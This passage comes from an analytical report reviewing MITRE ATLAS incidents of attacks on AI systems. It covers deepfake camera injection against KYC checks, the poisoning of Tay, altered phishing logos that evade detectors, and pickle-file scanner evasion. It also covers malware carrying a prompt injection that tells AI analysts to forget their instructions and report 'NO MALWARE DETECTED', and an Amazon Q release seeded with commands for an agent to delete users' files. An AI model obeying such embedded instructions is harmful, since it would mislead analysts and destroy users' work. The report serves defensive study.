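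It is also not obvious why Jaklitsch wore wigs. He didn't need them to make the selfie match the licence, since his own hair would have worked just as well. He also made little effort to resemble his victims. According to the blog Frank on Fraud, he appeared in a puffy wig and a beard whatever the victim's age or sex. He may have hoped to look like a different person each time in case somebody compared the applications.

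ID.me's system failed by accepting forged licences. It checked documents with a combination of AI and proprietary methods, and MITRE doesn't specify which let the forgeries through. If a model classified the licences as genuine, the case counts as evasion, though of a document checker and not of face recognition. If a conventional rule failed, no model made a mistake, and the number of ATLAS incidents in which a clearly hostile actor attacked a model and had a clear effect on a victim falls from five to four.

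### ProKYC: a tool on sale

Financial companies must verify new customers under "know your customer" (KYC) rules. In October 2024, researchers at the security company Cato Networks reported that ProKYC, a tool for defeating these checks, was on sale to criminals. It could create a false identity document and a matching deepfake selfie video. It mainly targeted accounts at companies such as cryptocurrency exchanges.

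The researchers observed only a product and its advertising. Criminals who sell to other criminals have strong reasons to exaggerate, and some cheat their buyers. MITRE names no customer, no account opened with the tool and no exchange that lost money, so the steps in its record are an inference about a typical fraud. The actor in the record is ProKYC itself, which MITRE calls a cybercriminal group.

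Reporters have tested at least one related tool. 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* describes how a journalist obtained Haotian AI, real-time face-swapping software popular with scammers, and saw their own face on another person during a Microsoft Teams call, including the stubble and the bags under the eyes. This is good evidence that a tool marketed to criminals can work. But Haotian AI is used to fool people on video calls, so the test doesn't show that either tool can pass a bank's automated check.

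### iProov's exercise

MITRE added the iProov exercise to ATLAS on 7 November 2025, the same day as ProKYC. The attack is similar, but iProov's red team actually carried it out. The team got past a mobile service's face recognition and liveness checks, including "active" checks, which ask the user to do something, and "passive" ones, which don't.

The tools were easy to get. According to the trade news site SecurityBrief, the team gathered identity data and high-definition photos of its targets, then used open-source software and publicly accessible images. MITRE's *Live Deepfake Image Injection to Evade Mobile KYC Verification* describes how the researchers streamed a face-swapped video with OBS, a free broadcasting program, and used a virtual camera app to feed it to the phone in place of the real camera's images. They then logged in under the victim's identity. MITRE writes that the researchers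 "could" have caused financial harm, but they did not cause any.

The route into the app was the same as in Shanghai. The main advance was that the video was a live face swap, which follows the attacker's movements. The attacker can turn left or smile when unexpectedly asked to, which isn't possible with a prepared animation. Asking for movements in a random order would therefore have been a better defence in 2018 than in 2024.

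iProov has an interest in the result. It sells protection against this type of attack, and Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* reports that the company presents its inclusion in ATLAS as recognition that the danger now goes beyond photos and masks held up to a camera. That claim is fair, and the Shanghai case supports it independently. The exercise itself is harder to assess. MITRE doesn't name the service or give the number of attempts, and the record cites no references. One success against an unnamed product can't tell a bank whether its own supplier would do any better.

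ATLAS labels ProKYC an incident and the iProov test an exercise. The exercise is stronger evidence that deepfakes can beat a phone's liveness check, because the researchers report passing one. ProKYC is better evidence of demand, assuming its sellers expected to find buyers.

### Police cases from 2025 and 2026

More recent police and court cases, all from China, confirm that criminals still use the method. Two are in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, which relies on machine-generated summaries:

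- In Nanjing, a man illegally bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to enter 23 victims' accounts on a financial platform. He stole 15,996 yuan and received a prison sentence of four and a half years, according to OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025).
- In Qingdao, police broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 moving face videos, which fraudsters used to register false accounts and run scams, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026).

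The Qingdao total counts videos, and the summary doesn't include how many of them passed a check or how much money the victims lost. The Nanjing case has an exact loss, but it averages only about 700 yuan (roughly $100) per account. The attacker had bought data on almost two million people, but evidently this did not make it easy to steal from them. The platform may have had other safeguards, or the police may have caught him early.

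The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, has a similar case from Hangzhou. Four people animated still photos to pass face checks on major platforms, took personal data from the accounts and sold it to fraud gangs. Here again, the face-check specialists were suppliers to other criminals. They reportedly earned 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), which is a more believable income for this kind of work than the $77 million in ATLAS.

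None of these cases gives a rate of fraud, and an impostor who passes undetected may never be counted. The concentration of cases in China may reflect how widely Chinese apps use face scans and how often the police there publicise such arrests. It isn't evidence that services in other countries are safer.

### Countermeasures

Deepfake detection software can help against an animated photo or a face swap, but it would miss a genuine recording of the victim. Defences against injection therefore need to establish where the video came from.

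*Virtual camera detection* describes a model trained on technical data from authentic user sessions to distinguish real cameras from virtual ones by how the camera behaves rather than what the picture shows. The paper reports that the model was effective at identifying injected video. An attacker with full control of a phone could presumably learn to imitate a real camera's behaviour, so the detector would need regular updates.

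One expert Lan interviewed, from the technology company H3C, suggested that phone manufacturers build in a security module to stop anyone from bypassing the camera. Another, RealAI's manager, recommended 3D face recognition and said that apps should refuse to run on phone emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone on a computer. The security module is probably the strongest idea, since the Shanghai method depended on altering the software above it. But it protects only people with newer phones, and a government service can't easily turn everyone else away.

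None of this would have stopped Jaklitsch, who sat in front of a real camera with his own face. It would have been more useful to check each licence against the supposed issuer's records and to look for repetition across applications. Frank on Fraud reports that Jaklitsch reused selfies and licence formats, gave the same phone numbers on many applications and had cards sent to the same address. ID.me eventually identified him through an internal investigation and referred the case to federal law enforcement.

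In Shanghai, too, the fraud was discovered outside the face check. The platform had accepted the face-check specialists' videos, and Yuan writes that the case against the specialists emerged from the investigation into the false invoices.

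## Attacks observed on live systems: Tay, VirusTotal and phishing pages

The frauds in Shanghai and California ended in court, where prosecutors had to establish what the defendants did. Four other ATLAS incidents never reached court, and the evidence for them is what operators and analysts noticed in a chatbot's posts, a detector's results or files uploaded by strangers. That evidence leaves little doubt that something unusual happened, but it is less reliable for determining what anyone intended or whether a model learned or misclassified anything as a result.

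| Incident | What people observed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | A chatbot posting abuse | How much of it Tay had learned and how much it repeated on command |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Many altered copies of one ransomware file | Who uploaded them, why, and whether any model changed |
| Phishing pages, 2022 | Fake login pages with odd logos | Whether the phishers changed the logos to fool a detector |
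| Skynet, 2025 | Malware containing a message to AI tools | Whether the author ever meant to use it |

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and aimed it at people aged 18 to 24. Earlier chatbots had followed scripts, but Tay's conversations could change how it talked. MITRE attributes the attack to users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, and divides it into four steps:

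1. **AI Model Access.** The users talked to Tay by sending it Twitter messages, as anyone could.
2. **Initial Access.** Tay used its conversations as training data, so the messages gave the users a way to influence it. MITRE treats this as a supply chain attack on Tay's data.
3. **Persistence.** The users kept sending racist and offensive language, which skewed Tay's data towards it. They did this with a "repeat after me" function that made Tay repeat anything they said.
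4. **Impact.** Tay began to use similar language unprompted with innocent users.

Microsoft took Tay down within 24 hours. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended the chatbot within 16 hours of its launch, after it had tweeted more than 96,000 times. That is about 100 tweets a minute, so staff could hardly have read them all before they appeared.

At first Microsoft said it was making "adjustments", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That Friday the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He blamed a coordinated attack by a small group that had exploited a vulnerability, but accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing it. PCWorld pointed out that Lee did not explain how the attack worked.

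Without that explanation, it is hard to tell whether "poisoning" is the right word. Tay could have come to post abuse in at least three ways:

- It repeated a user's words on command. Tay would have learned nothing, although the abuse would still have appeared under the name of a Microsoft product.
- It picked up a user's language during a conversation and used it only with that user.
- It learned from some users and then used what it had learned with others.

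Tay was poisoned in the full sense only if abuse from some users changed what it said to others. MITRE says this happened. PCWorld reports that many people believed Tay both repeated the phrases and added them to its vocabulary, and Lee's remark that AI systems feed off both good and bad interactions suggests the same. But none of these sources shows that a particular phrase taught by some users later appeared in an unprompted tweet. Microsoft's logs could presumably have shown whether any did.

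Some of Tay's output may not have come from users. Wikipedia describes almost identical replies in which Tay condemned Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. Gizmodo wrote that Tay seemed "hard-wired" to reject Gamergate, and a protest campaign accused Microsoft of editing the tweets. If some replies were fixed text, Tay's tweets are an unreliable record of what it had learned.

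MITRE also conflates echoing with learning in its third step. The "repeat after me" function would have skewed Tay's data only if Tay learned from the exchanges in which it was repeating things. That is plausible, since Tay used its interactions as training data, and 16 hours could be long enough for a system that updates continuously. "Poisoning" therefore probably describes part of what happened, but it may not describe the worst tweets, because users could most reliably make Tay say something outrageous by dictating it.

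The answer affects what a developer should do. Removing a repeat command is easy, but making a chatbot learn safely from strangers is much harder, because the developer has to decide which conversations to trust and keep the rest out of the training data.

Whether Tay only echoed its users also affects the count of incidents in which a clearly hostile actor attacked a model and clearly affected a victim. Tay is one of five such incidents. If it only echoed, the 4chan users misused a feature instead of corrupting a model, and the count falls to four. MITRE reports that Tay produced abuse unprompted, which is a reasonable ground for keeping it in the count, but an example would make the report more convincing.

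### Altered ransomware on VirusTotal

VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and see whether dozens of antivirus products flag it as malicious. Security companies also use it as a source of new malware, so files uploaded by strangers can reach the people and models that learn to recognise threats.

In the case MITRE dates to 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Many samples had reached VirusTotal within a short time, so the researchers compared them. The text strings inside the files were equivalent, and the code was between 74% and 98% similar. All the samples had the same compile time, which is when source code is turned into a finished program.

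The researchers concluded that somebody had altered one file with metame, a publicly available "metamorphic" tool. Such tools replace a program's instructions with different ones that are meant to do the same job. This explanation fits the evidence well because metame would have changed the code without needing to change the strings or the compile time. Separately built versions of the ransomware would normally have different compile times, so the shared compile time is strong evidence that the files had a common origin.

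The alterations broke many of the files. MITRE writes in its description that the variants would not always run, but in the last step that most of them won't. Even so, several security vendors began to classify the files as members of the ransomware family.

According to MITRE, the altered samples "poisoned the dataset" that models use to recognise this family. But MITRE doesn't name a vendor that trained on the files or describe any model that classified other files differently afterwards. The vendors' verdicts have simpler explanations. A model that had never trained on the altered files could have recognised them because they resembled the original, as a good detector should, or a conventional rule could have matched the unchanged strings.

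The vendors may not even have been wrong. A broken copy of ransomware can't encrypt files, but it did come from that ransomware, and few people would object if their antivirus software deleted it. The harm would come later, if a model trained on thousands of broken files began to miss working ransomware or block harmless programs, but there is no evidence of either. Of the 12 incidents with a clear effect on a victim, this one had the mildest effect.

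At least three motives fit what McAfee saw:

- The uploader wanted to corrupt the data that vendors learn from. Broken files would do for this purpose, since they only have to look like ransomware.
- The uploader was a criminal who wanted to know which variants the antivirus products would miss. But a careful criminal would avoid a site that passes new samples to defenders.
- The uploader was a researcher, a student or a hobbyist trying out metame or comparing antivirus products.

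The broken files don't help much in determining whether the uploader was a poisoner or an experimenter. A poisoner might not care whether the files ran, and an experimenter with a crude tool would have produced the same broken files by accident. The number of uploads doesn't help either, because an automated tool can produce a large batch as easily as a small one.

Better evidence of intent would have to come from outside the files, such as other uploads or repeated checks of the results by the same account, or the use of working variants in real attacks. MITRE reports none of these and cites no references, so McAfee's observations are the only evidence. They show a weakness in how the industry collects its data, since one unidentified person could fill a shared source with near-copies, but they don't establish that the episode was a deliberate poisoning attack.

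### Phishing pages with altered logos

A phishing page imitates a company's login page to collect passwords. Some detectors use image models to recognise the brand, because a page that looks like PayPal's but has an unrelated address is probably a fake. A phisher who alters the logo may therefore get past the model while still fooling people.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined such pages from a detector in commercial use, and MITRE later made a case study of them. Two of the six authors worked at Norton Research Group, which MITRE lists as the reporter.

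The study grew out of a seminar on machine learning security in July 2022. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, people from industry kept telling the academics that "real attackers guess". Researchers, meanwhile, were publishing attacks that, like Kaspersky's, calculate a gradient to find the most effective changes. The team searched the AI Incident Database for incidents in which someone had fooled a model with specially crafted inputs, and found none. It then asked a well-known security company for data.

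The company's detector combined several image classifiers, each of which looked for a different sign of phishing, such as resemblance to a brand or the presence of a form to fill in. Together they produced a phishing score, and the system used the score to block or allow the page. The researchers chose their pages in three stages:

1. They started with about 9,000 samples from July 2022 on which the detector was uncertain. These were close to the border between phishing and legitimate pages, so the company's experts had to check them by hand.
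2. They found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and set these aside.
3. They took a small subset of the rest, 100 pages, and recorded how each differed from the real thing.

| Difference | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropped logo or page | 20 |
| Company name missing | 16 |
| Logo image missing | 13 |
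| Another logo image used instead | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some of the 100 pages combined more than one technique. None of the techniques requires more than basic image editing. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of all 100 pages, which makes this the easiest of the four incidents for an outsider to check. MITRE dates the incident to December 2022, when the paper appeared, but the pages were from July.

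### What the altered pages got past

MITRE says the altered pages evaded the model used to detect resemblance to a brand, but that other parts of the system flagged them. This is a good argument for combining several models, because blurring a logo may hide the brand but leaves the password field visible.

Apruzzese and colleagues, however, say the detector was uncertain and left the decision to human experts. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), a later study that reused the pages, reports that they bypassed the detector. These accounts are consistent if the other models raised the score enough to send a page for review but not enough to block it.

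That would matter to anyone who visited the page before the review. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) describe a similar detector at a large security company they call "Sigma". The detector compares each web page with the sites of the brands it tracks and takes the highest confidence score. It treats pages with high scores as phishing and those with low scores as harmless. Pages in between go into a queue for a human analyst, because blocking them automatically would block too many legitimate sites. In the meantime the detector lets users see them, although the company's other defences may stop some.

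If the detector in the ATLAS case worked the same way, "flagged" means only that somebody would eventually look at the page. Neither team reports how many people entered a password on these pages.

Draganovic and colleagues tested whether such pages would fool people. They showed 126 participants screenshots of pages that had got past Sigma's stricter threshold in late 2022, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some well-made pages fooled most participants, even IT experts, but most people easily recognised others as phishing. Most of the pages the company supplied were crude. An alteration that stops a model from recognising a logo can also make the page look wrong to its intended victim, which limits how much a phisher can alter it.

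### Did the phishers mean to fool the detector?

The pages alone can't show whether anyone was trying to evade the detector, although MITRE calls the case an "attempted evasion". A blurred logo could come from a poor screenshot, and a missing one from careless copying. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* acknowledges that being certain would require asking the person who made the page. On their conference poster, Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted.

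Background patterns, masking and disguised "log in" text are harder to explain as carelessness, so at least some phishers probably had automated detectors in mind. But these are the three rarest items in the table, and the more common differences are weaker evidence of that intent.

The phishers were hostile to their victims whether or not the changes were deliberate. But if the changes were accidental, nobody attacked the model, and the case should not count as an attack on AI, even when every arguable answer is counted as a yes.

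### Do attackers need gradients?

The study's title makes a stronger claim than its conclusion. Apruzzese and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used gradients against the detector, but when their slides return near the end to whether real attackers compute gradients, the answer is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

The researchers studied only pages the detector was uncertain about, which also makes it hard to find the most skilful attackers. A perfect attack would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would not be in the sample. They examined the pages by hand, and could have missed changes calculated from a gradient, which can be too small to see. The study is good evidence that simple tricks can confuse a commercial model, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses more sophisticated methods.

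Apruzzese and colleagues argue more persuasively that an attacker will choose the easiest method that works, and they support this with two further cases.

Facebook's spam detection system has four layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on sending many queries. Every layer combines machine learning with other methods, and deep learning is most useful in the last one, which few events reach. The system also delays its response and uses several layers to decide on it, so a spammer may never learn which part caught the message, or that a model was involved. In its edge AI exercise, Microsoft's red team kept adjusting an input until a model got it wrong, which is difficult without that feedback.

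The other case is a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries, the usual academic way to measure the effort an attack takes, would therefore miss much of that effort, which is people's time. Although the contestants were not criminals, criminals have at least as much reason to save time.

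Academic researchers have largely ignored these costs. The team reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three gave a cost in money, and none included human effort.

The poster also quotes Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without an obvious common mark, not optimising a malicious input. This supports the view that attackers have other priorities, but it also suggests that a gang with such a tool could add optimisation cheaply. If Elze is right that language models make security products easier to take apart, the cost argument is weaker now than it was in 2022.

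*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may not compute gradients, but suggests that they could search by trial and error instead, making random changes to a file, keeping the one that helped most and repeating. They would need only to see how the detector responds, so hiding a model's internals does not guarantee that it is safe. The paper gives no example of an attacker who has used this method.

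By contrast, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) agrees with Apruzzese and colleagues. It covers systems that detect network intruders. Outsiders can't inspect these models or send them test queries, and the features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't freely change one at a time. The paper considers simple changes, made without any knowledge of the model, the most practical attack.

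This reasoning is sound for a detector deep inside a victim's network, but less so for products an attacker can buy and take apart, as Skylight did with Cylance's antivirus. The 2026 paper also cites the earlier team's finding instead of offering new observations of attackers. More than three years later, the claim that real attackers avoid gradients still depends heavily on a lack of evidence that they use them.

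### Skynet

Malware analysts increasingly give suspicious programs to language models, which can explain the recovered code within seconds. A malware author can therefore try to influence the analyst's model with text placed in the program. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes one such attempt.

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a program to VirusTotal that its author had apparently named Skynet. The program attempted indirect prompt injection. It contained a message, with several spelling mistakes, telling any model that read the code to forget its previous instructions, act as a calculator and reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED".

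Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the message and continued their analysis. The researchers thought the message was poorly worded and probably nowhere near working. They tested only two models from one company, so it might have worked on other analysis tools of the time, but there is no evidence that it did.

The rest of the program leaves its purpose unclear. It checked whether it was running on a virtual machine, where analysts often study malware. It tried to read the user's private SSH key and two other files. It also unpacked a copy of Tor, software for anonymous communication, and set up a connection that an attacker could have used to send the files out. But it only displayed what it had gathered, and it used Linux-style formatting for some Windows file paths.

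The program also stopped if it found a file called "skynet.bypass". Either a criminal or a hobbyist might add such a switch to avoid running the program on their own computer, so it does not show which kind of author wrote it. Check Point was tempted to call the program a test or an isolated component, but could only guess at the author's motives, which might have included curiosity or a personal statement.

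MITRE divides the Skynet case into eight steps, including evading an AI model and sending out stolen files. According to its notes, the message didn't work on the tested models and the files never left the machine. A reader who counted techniques without reading the notes would wrongly count both steps as successes. The phishing record has a similar problem, because its last two steps describe what could happen to victims if a page escaped detection.

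Check Point's *AI Evasion* calls Skynet the first documented malware to use prompt injection against AI detection. In a news report in the AI Incident Database, Eli Smadja, a research manager at the company, called the program "naive" but expected attackers' methods to improve. Check Point sells security products and benefits from concern about new threats, but its comparison with earlier defences is reasonable. When analysts began running malware in isolated test environments, or sandboxes, malware authors developed hundreds of ways to detect or escape them.

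Check Point Research notes that some analysts let their models run commands on a computer. Besides causing a wrong verdict, a successful message could let malware take control of such a model and use the analyst's own tools against them.

In the July 2026 release of ATLAS, 13 months after Skynet's discovery, Skynet is still the only incident in which malware carries a message meant to deceive an AI analyst, although many more such attacks were expected. LAMEHUG and SesameOp, also from 2025, used AI services to carry out attacks, not to hide from detection. The closest later example, which is not in ATLAS, is an attempt to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer that Unit 42 reported in March 2026. Its aim was similar, but the hidden text was on a web page, not in malware.

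The lack of later cases is only modestly reassuring. Researchers noticed Skynet's message while examining a file they already found suspicious. If such a message worked, the file would be marked as harmless, and a human analyst would have less reason to open it.

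## Intrusions into AI software and its supply chain

The attacks on Tay and the phishing detector depended on what a model learned or misjudged. In four other ATLAS incidents, attackers came through the software around a model: a framework for running AI workloads, a site for sharing models, a coding assistant's release process, and a package that lets AI agents send email. Researchers saw direct evidence of harm only in ShadowRay, the attack on the framework. The email package probably copied some users' messages to the attacker, and the other two cases have no known victims. There is no evidence that an attacker changed what a model had learned in any of the four.

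### ShadowRay and the disputed flaw in Ray

Ray, which Anyscale maintains, spreads AI work over a group of machines called a cluster. Developers submit work through its Jobs API, an interface that accepts any code, including operating system commands. At the time of the attacks, the interface required no authorisation, so anyone who could reach a cluster's dashboard over the network could run code on that cluster.

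Security researchers reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale in late 2023. Anyscale fixed four but disputed the fifth, the open Jobs API, listed publicly as CVE-2023-48022. Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022* gives Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network. According to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, Anyscale planned to add authorisation in a later version but had delayed it because the work was complex and might break existing software.

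Anyscale had a point, because Ray is designed to run the code people submit and its documentation told users to isolate their clusters. But the dashboard listened on every network interface by default, and Oligo Security found that the official guide to one common way of deploying Ray encouraged users to expose the dashboard, so a team that followed that guide could put its cluster on the public internet.

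The dispute also meant that many users never heard about the flaw. It had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but many scanning tools ignore disputed entries, and Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities didn't list it at the time. Oligo Security therefore called it a "shadow vulnerability". The gap was real, though Oligo also benefits from pointing out what scanners miss, because it sells software that monitors programs as they run.

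Ray has apparently since added token authentication, which would let users require a credential for the interface. GitLab's advisory on the flaw now links to Ray's documentation on the feature.

### What the attackers did and what they could have done

Oligo Security published its findings in March 2024. MITRE divides the attack into seven steps and describes each as something an adversary "can" or "could" do, although four also mention something the researchers saw. The table uses Oligo's report to separate what the researchers saw from what an adversary could do.

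| ATLAS step | What the researchers observed | What was only possible |
|---|---|---|
| Find exposed clusters | Commands that made a compromised machine announce itself to the attackers | Scanning for Ray dashboards |
| Run code through the Jobs API | Attackers' commands in the clusters' job histories | – |
| Collect models and data | Companies' AI workloads running on compromised clusters | Theft of a model or dataset |
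| Collect credentials | Exposed keys for other machines, cloud accounts, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Stripe; commands that read password hashes | Use of the exposed keys |
| Send data out | Reverse shells | Removal of models |
| Replace the victim's models | Hugging Face tokens that would have allowed it | The replacement itself |
| Cause financial harm | Cryptocurrency miners | Drained payment accounts |

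A reverse shell is a connection that the victim's machine opens to the attacker, who can then run commands on that machine. A miner uses the machine's processors to earn cryptocurrency.

The "could" in the second step is too cautious, since attackers did run code through the Jobs API, but it is right in the sixth, because nobody reported a replaced model. It is less clear whether attackers stole credentials, because the researchers saw keys on machines that intruders controlled but did not see an intruder copy them. They did find that attackers had repeatedly run a command to display the file of password hashes, the scrambled form in which a computer stores passwords. The companies had to replace every key whether or not it had been copied.

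The starting date is also uncertain. The earliest miner the researchers noticed dates from 21 February 2024, so the firmly dated evidence covers about five weeks, to the end of March. They got the earlier date of 5 September 2023 by looking up an internet address and finding that it had accepted connections on the relevant port since then. An open port shows that somebody could connect, but not that anybody had broken in. Even counting from that day, the period is slightly less than seven months, so "at least seven months" slightly overstates it.

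MITRE's *ShadowRay*, the campaign's entry in ATT&CK, gives the same dates, September 2023 to March 2024, but cites the same report, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The campaign's inclusion in ATT&CK does mean that it met that catalogue's stricter standard of evidence.

### The estimate of nearly $1 billion

Oligo Security estimated that the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" were worth almost a billion dollars. MITRE omits the "might" and gives the figure as the value of the compromised machines.

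The company did not publish its full calculation. It gives only one price, up to $858,480 a year to rent a top graphics-processor machine from Amazon. At that rate, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. The researchers had found hundreds of compromised clusters with many machines in each, so a total of that order isn't absurd. But $858,480 is the top of the price range, and there is no evidence that the attackers held most of these machines for close to a year.

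More importantly, the victims still owned their machines afterwards, so the billion dollars is a poor guide to what anyone gained or lost, as is the $77 million in the Shanghai fraud. The victims lost computing time, paid higher cloud bills and had to clean up their systems, while the attackers earned whatever the mining brought in. One attacker ranked 148th of 3,216 miners in a shared mining pool, which suggests a serious operation, but the researchers didn't convert this ranking into money.

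### A second campaign against Ray

In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) of Oligo Security describe a new campaign that used the same flaw. They attribute the attacks to a different group, which used the name IronErn440 and may have been active since September 2024.

The new attackers relied more on Ray itself. Ray's scheduler lets a developer choose which machine runs a job, so the attackers listed every machine in a cluster and sent their program to each. When a command failed, they used the error messages in the dashboard to correct it. To avoid attention, their program took up only about 60% of a cluster's processors and hid its use of graphics chips from Ray's monitoring. It also shut down rival criminals' miners and blocked the servers those miners relied on.

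Infected machines checked for new instructions every 15 minutes. The attackers kept the instructions on GitLab, a code-hosting site, until GitLab removed their account on 5 November 2025. Five days later they were using a GitHub repository, and when it was removed on 17 November, they opened another the same day.

Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote some of the code, because it contained needless messages and the tidy explanatory comments typical of such models. This is plausible, but style is weak evidence of authorship. For victims, the open interface that let the code run matters more than who wrote it.

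The researchers counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. This is a count of possible targets, because they confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised and note that others are honeypots, decoys that defenders set up to attract attackers. Still, the increase suggests that the publicity in 2024 did little to keep new users from exposing their servers.

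MITRE revised its ShadowRay record on 31 July 2026 but did not add this campaign, and the collection has no separate case for it.

### The broken pickle files on Hugging Face

ShadowRay's victims had left a door open. The malicious models on Hugging Face required a victim to come and fetch them.

Developers often save a model as a pickle file, a Python format that stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can include ordinary program code, so opening someone else's pickle file runs whatever code its author put there. Hugging Face warns users about this and checks uploads with Picklescan, a tool that looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones.

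On 6 February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs (2025) announced that it had found two malicious models that the check had missed. The trick exploited a difference between how Picklescan read a file and how Python did:

1. The author placed the malicious code at the start of the file and a fault further on.
2. Picklescan first checked that the whole file was valid. It met the fault, reported an error and did not flag the dangerous code.
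3. Python carried out the instructions in order, without checking the rest first. It ran the malicious code, reached the fault and only then stopped.

The user would see an error message, but by then the code would have opened a reverse shell to a fixed internet address.

To confirm the explanation, ReversingLabs built a harmless pickle file that wrote a short text file to disk. Picklescan flagged it. The researchers then inserted one invalid byte just before the end. The scanner reported only an error, but loading the file still wrote the text to disk.

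This experiment is good evidence that the weakness was real, but ReversingLabs thought Picklescan probably failed to flag the two models because their author had compressed them in the 7z format instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP. MITRE mentions only the broken file.

The unusual format also made the models less dangerous, because PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open them. A victim would have had to unpack the file some other way first. The models weren't disguised as popular ones to attract users, and one repository's name was mostly zeros. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a proof of concept than a finished attack.

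MITRE names no victim and accurately presents the crucial step as conditional, describing what would happen "if a user loaded the malicious model". Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report on 20 January and changed Picklescan to recognise threats in broken files. The change deals with this trick, but Picklescan still relies on a list of forbidden functions, which is easy to get around. Researchers at another company, Checkmarx, had already found functions that could run code but were not on the list.

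### The Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant. In July 2025, an intruder added code to an official release of its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The extension had nearly one million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*.

According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a GitHub access token in the configuration for building the extension had broader permissions than it should have had. On 13 July, somebody with the username lkmanka58 used the token to add code to the extension's public repository. Amazon's release process automatically included this code in version 1.84.0, which came out four days later.

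The added code was meant to start an Amazon Q agent on the user's computer, let it use every tool without confirmation, and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS inspected the code and found that a syntax error had stopped it from running. The company removed version 1.84.0, replaced the token and released version 1.85.0.

No customer is known to have lost anything. AWS has an obvious interest in reporting this, but outsiders could also examine the malicious change because it was made in a public repository. BeyondMachines calls the company's initial response opaque and dates the first public acknowledgement to 23 July, six days after the release.

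MITRE's record contradicts itself on the outcome. The summary mentions the syntax error, but the last four steps use the past tense for things that never happened, ending with the agent deleting files and cloud resources. The ShadowRay record has the opposite problem, using "could" for things attackers actually did.

#### The intruder's motive

The intruder contacted the news site 404 Media and claimed to want to expose Amazon's "AI security theater", as CyberInsider also reports. If so, the attack was a protest, and the syntax error may have been deliberate. It is equally possible that the error was a mistake and the intruder invented this motive afterwards.

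The difference affects the earlier count of hostile actors, which excludes people who break in to expose a weakness. The PyTorch case was arguable because the uploader claimed to be a researcher. A reader could fairly treat this case the same way, which would reduce the number of clearly hostile actors from 13 to 12. The main reason to keep it at 13 is that the code contained detailed instructions for destroying strangers' work, whereas someone who only wanted to embarrass Amazon could have made the extension display a message.

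### The Postmark package

Postmark, a service that sends email for businesses, wrote an MCP server and put the code on GitHub. An MCP server is a small program that lets an AI agent use an outside tool through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Postmark had not published the program on npm, the main public source of JavaScript packages, so somebody else was able to take the name "postmark-mcp" there.

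The impostor first uploaded working copies of Postmark's code. Version 1.0.16 then added a single line that blind-copied the attacker on every email the user's agent sent. The agent could not detect this because the tool added the address internally, where it was not visible to the model. The same line would have worked just as well in a program that didn't use AI.

The security company Koi discovered the change in September 2025. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, credits Google's open-source security team with the same finding, that the package became malicious in version 1.0.16.

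#### How long users trusted it

Koi describes a reputable developer whose tool worked well for 15 versions and became part of people's daily work before it became malicious. Postmark describes the developer as an impostor who built trust in order to abuse it. MITRE adds that the attacker waited until the package had more than 1,000 downloads a week.

According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, the package appeared on 15 September and the malicious version on 17 September. If that is right, the package was harmless for only two days, and the attacker could not have waited for a weekly download figure. Publishing 15 harmless versions in that time may still have made the package look established to someone glancing at its history.

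#### How many users it affected

Koi estimated that the attack affected about 300 organisations by assuming that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each by a different organisation. It then assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gave 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi calls this calculation guesswork.

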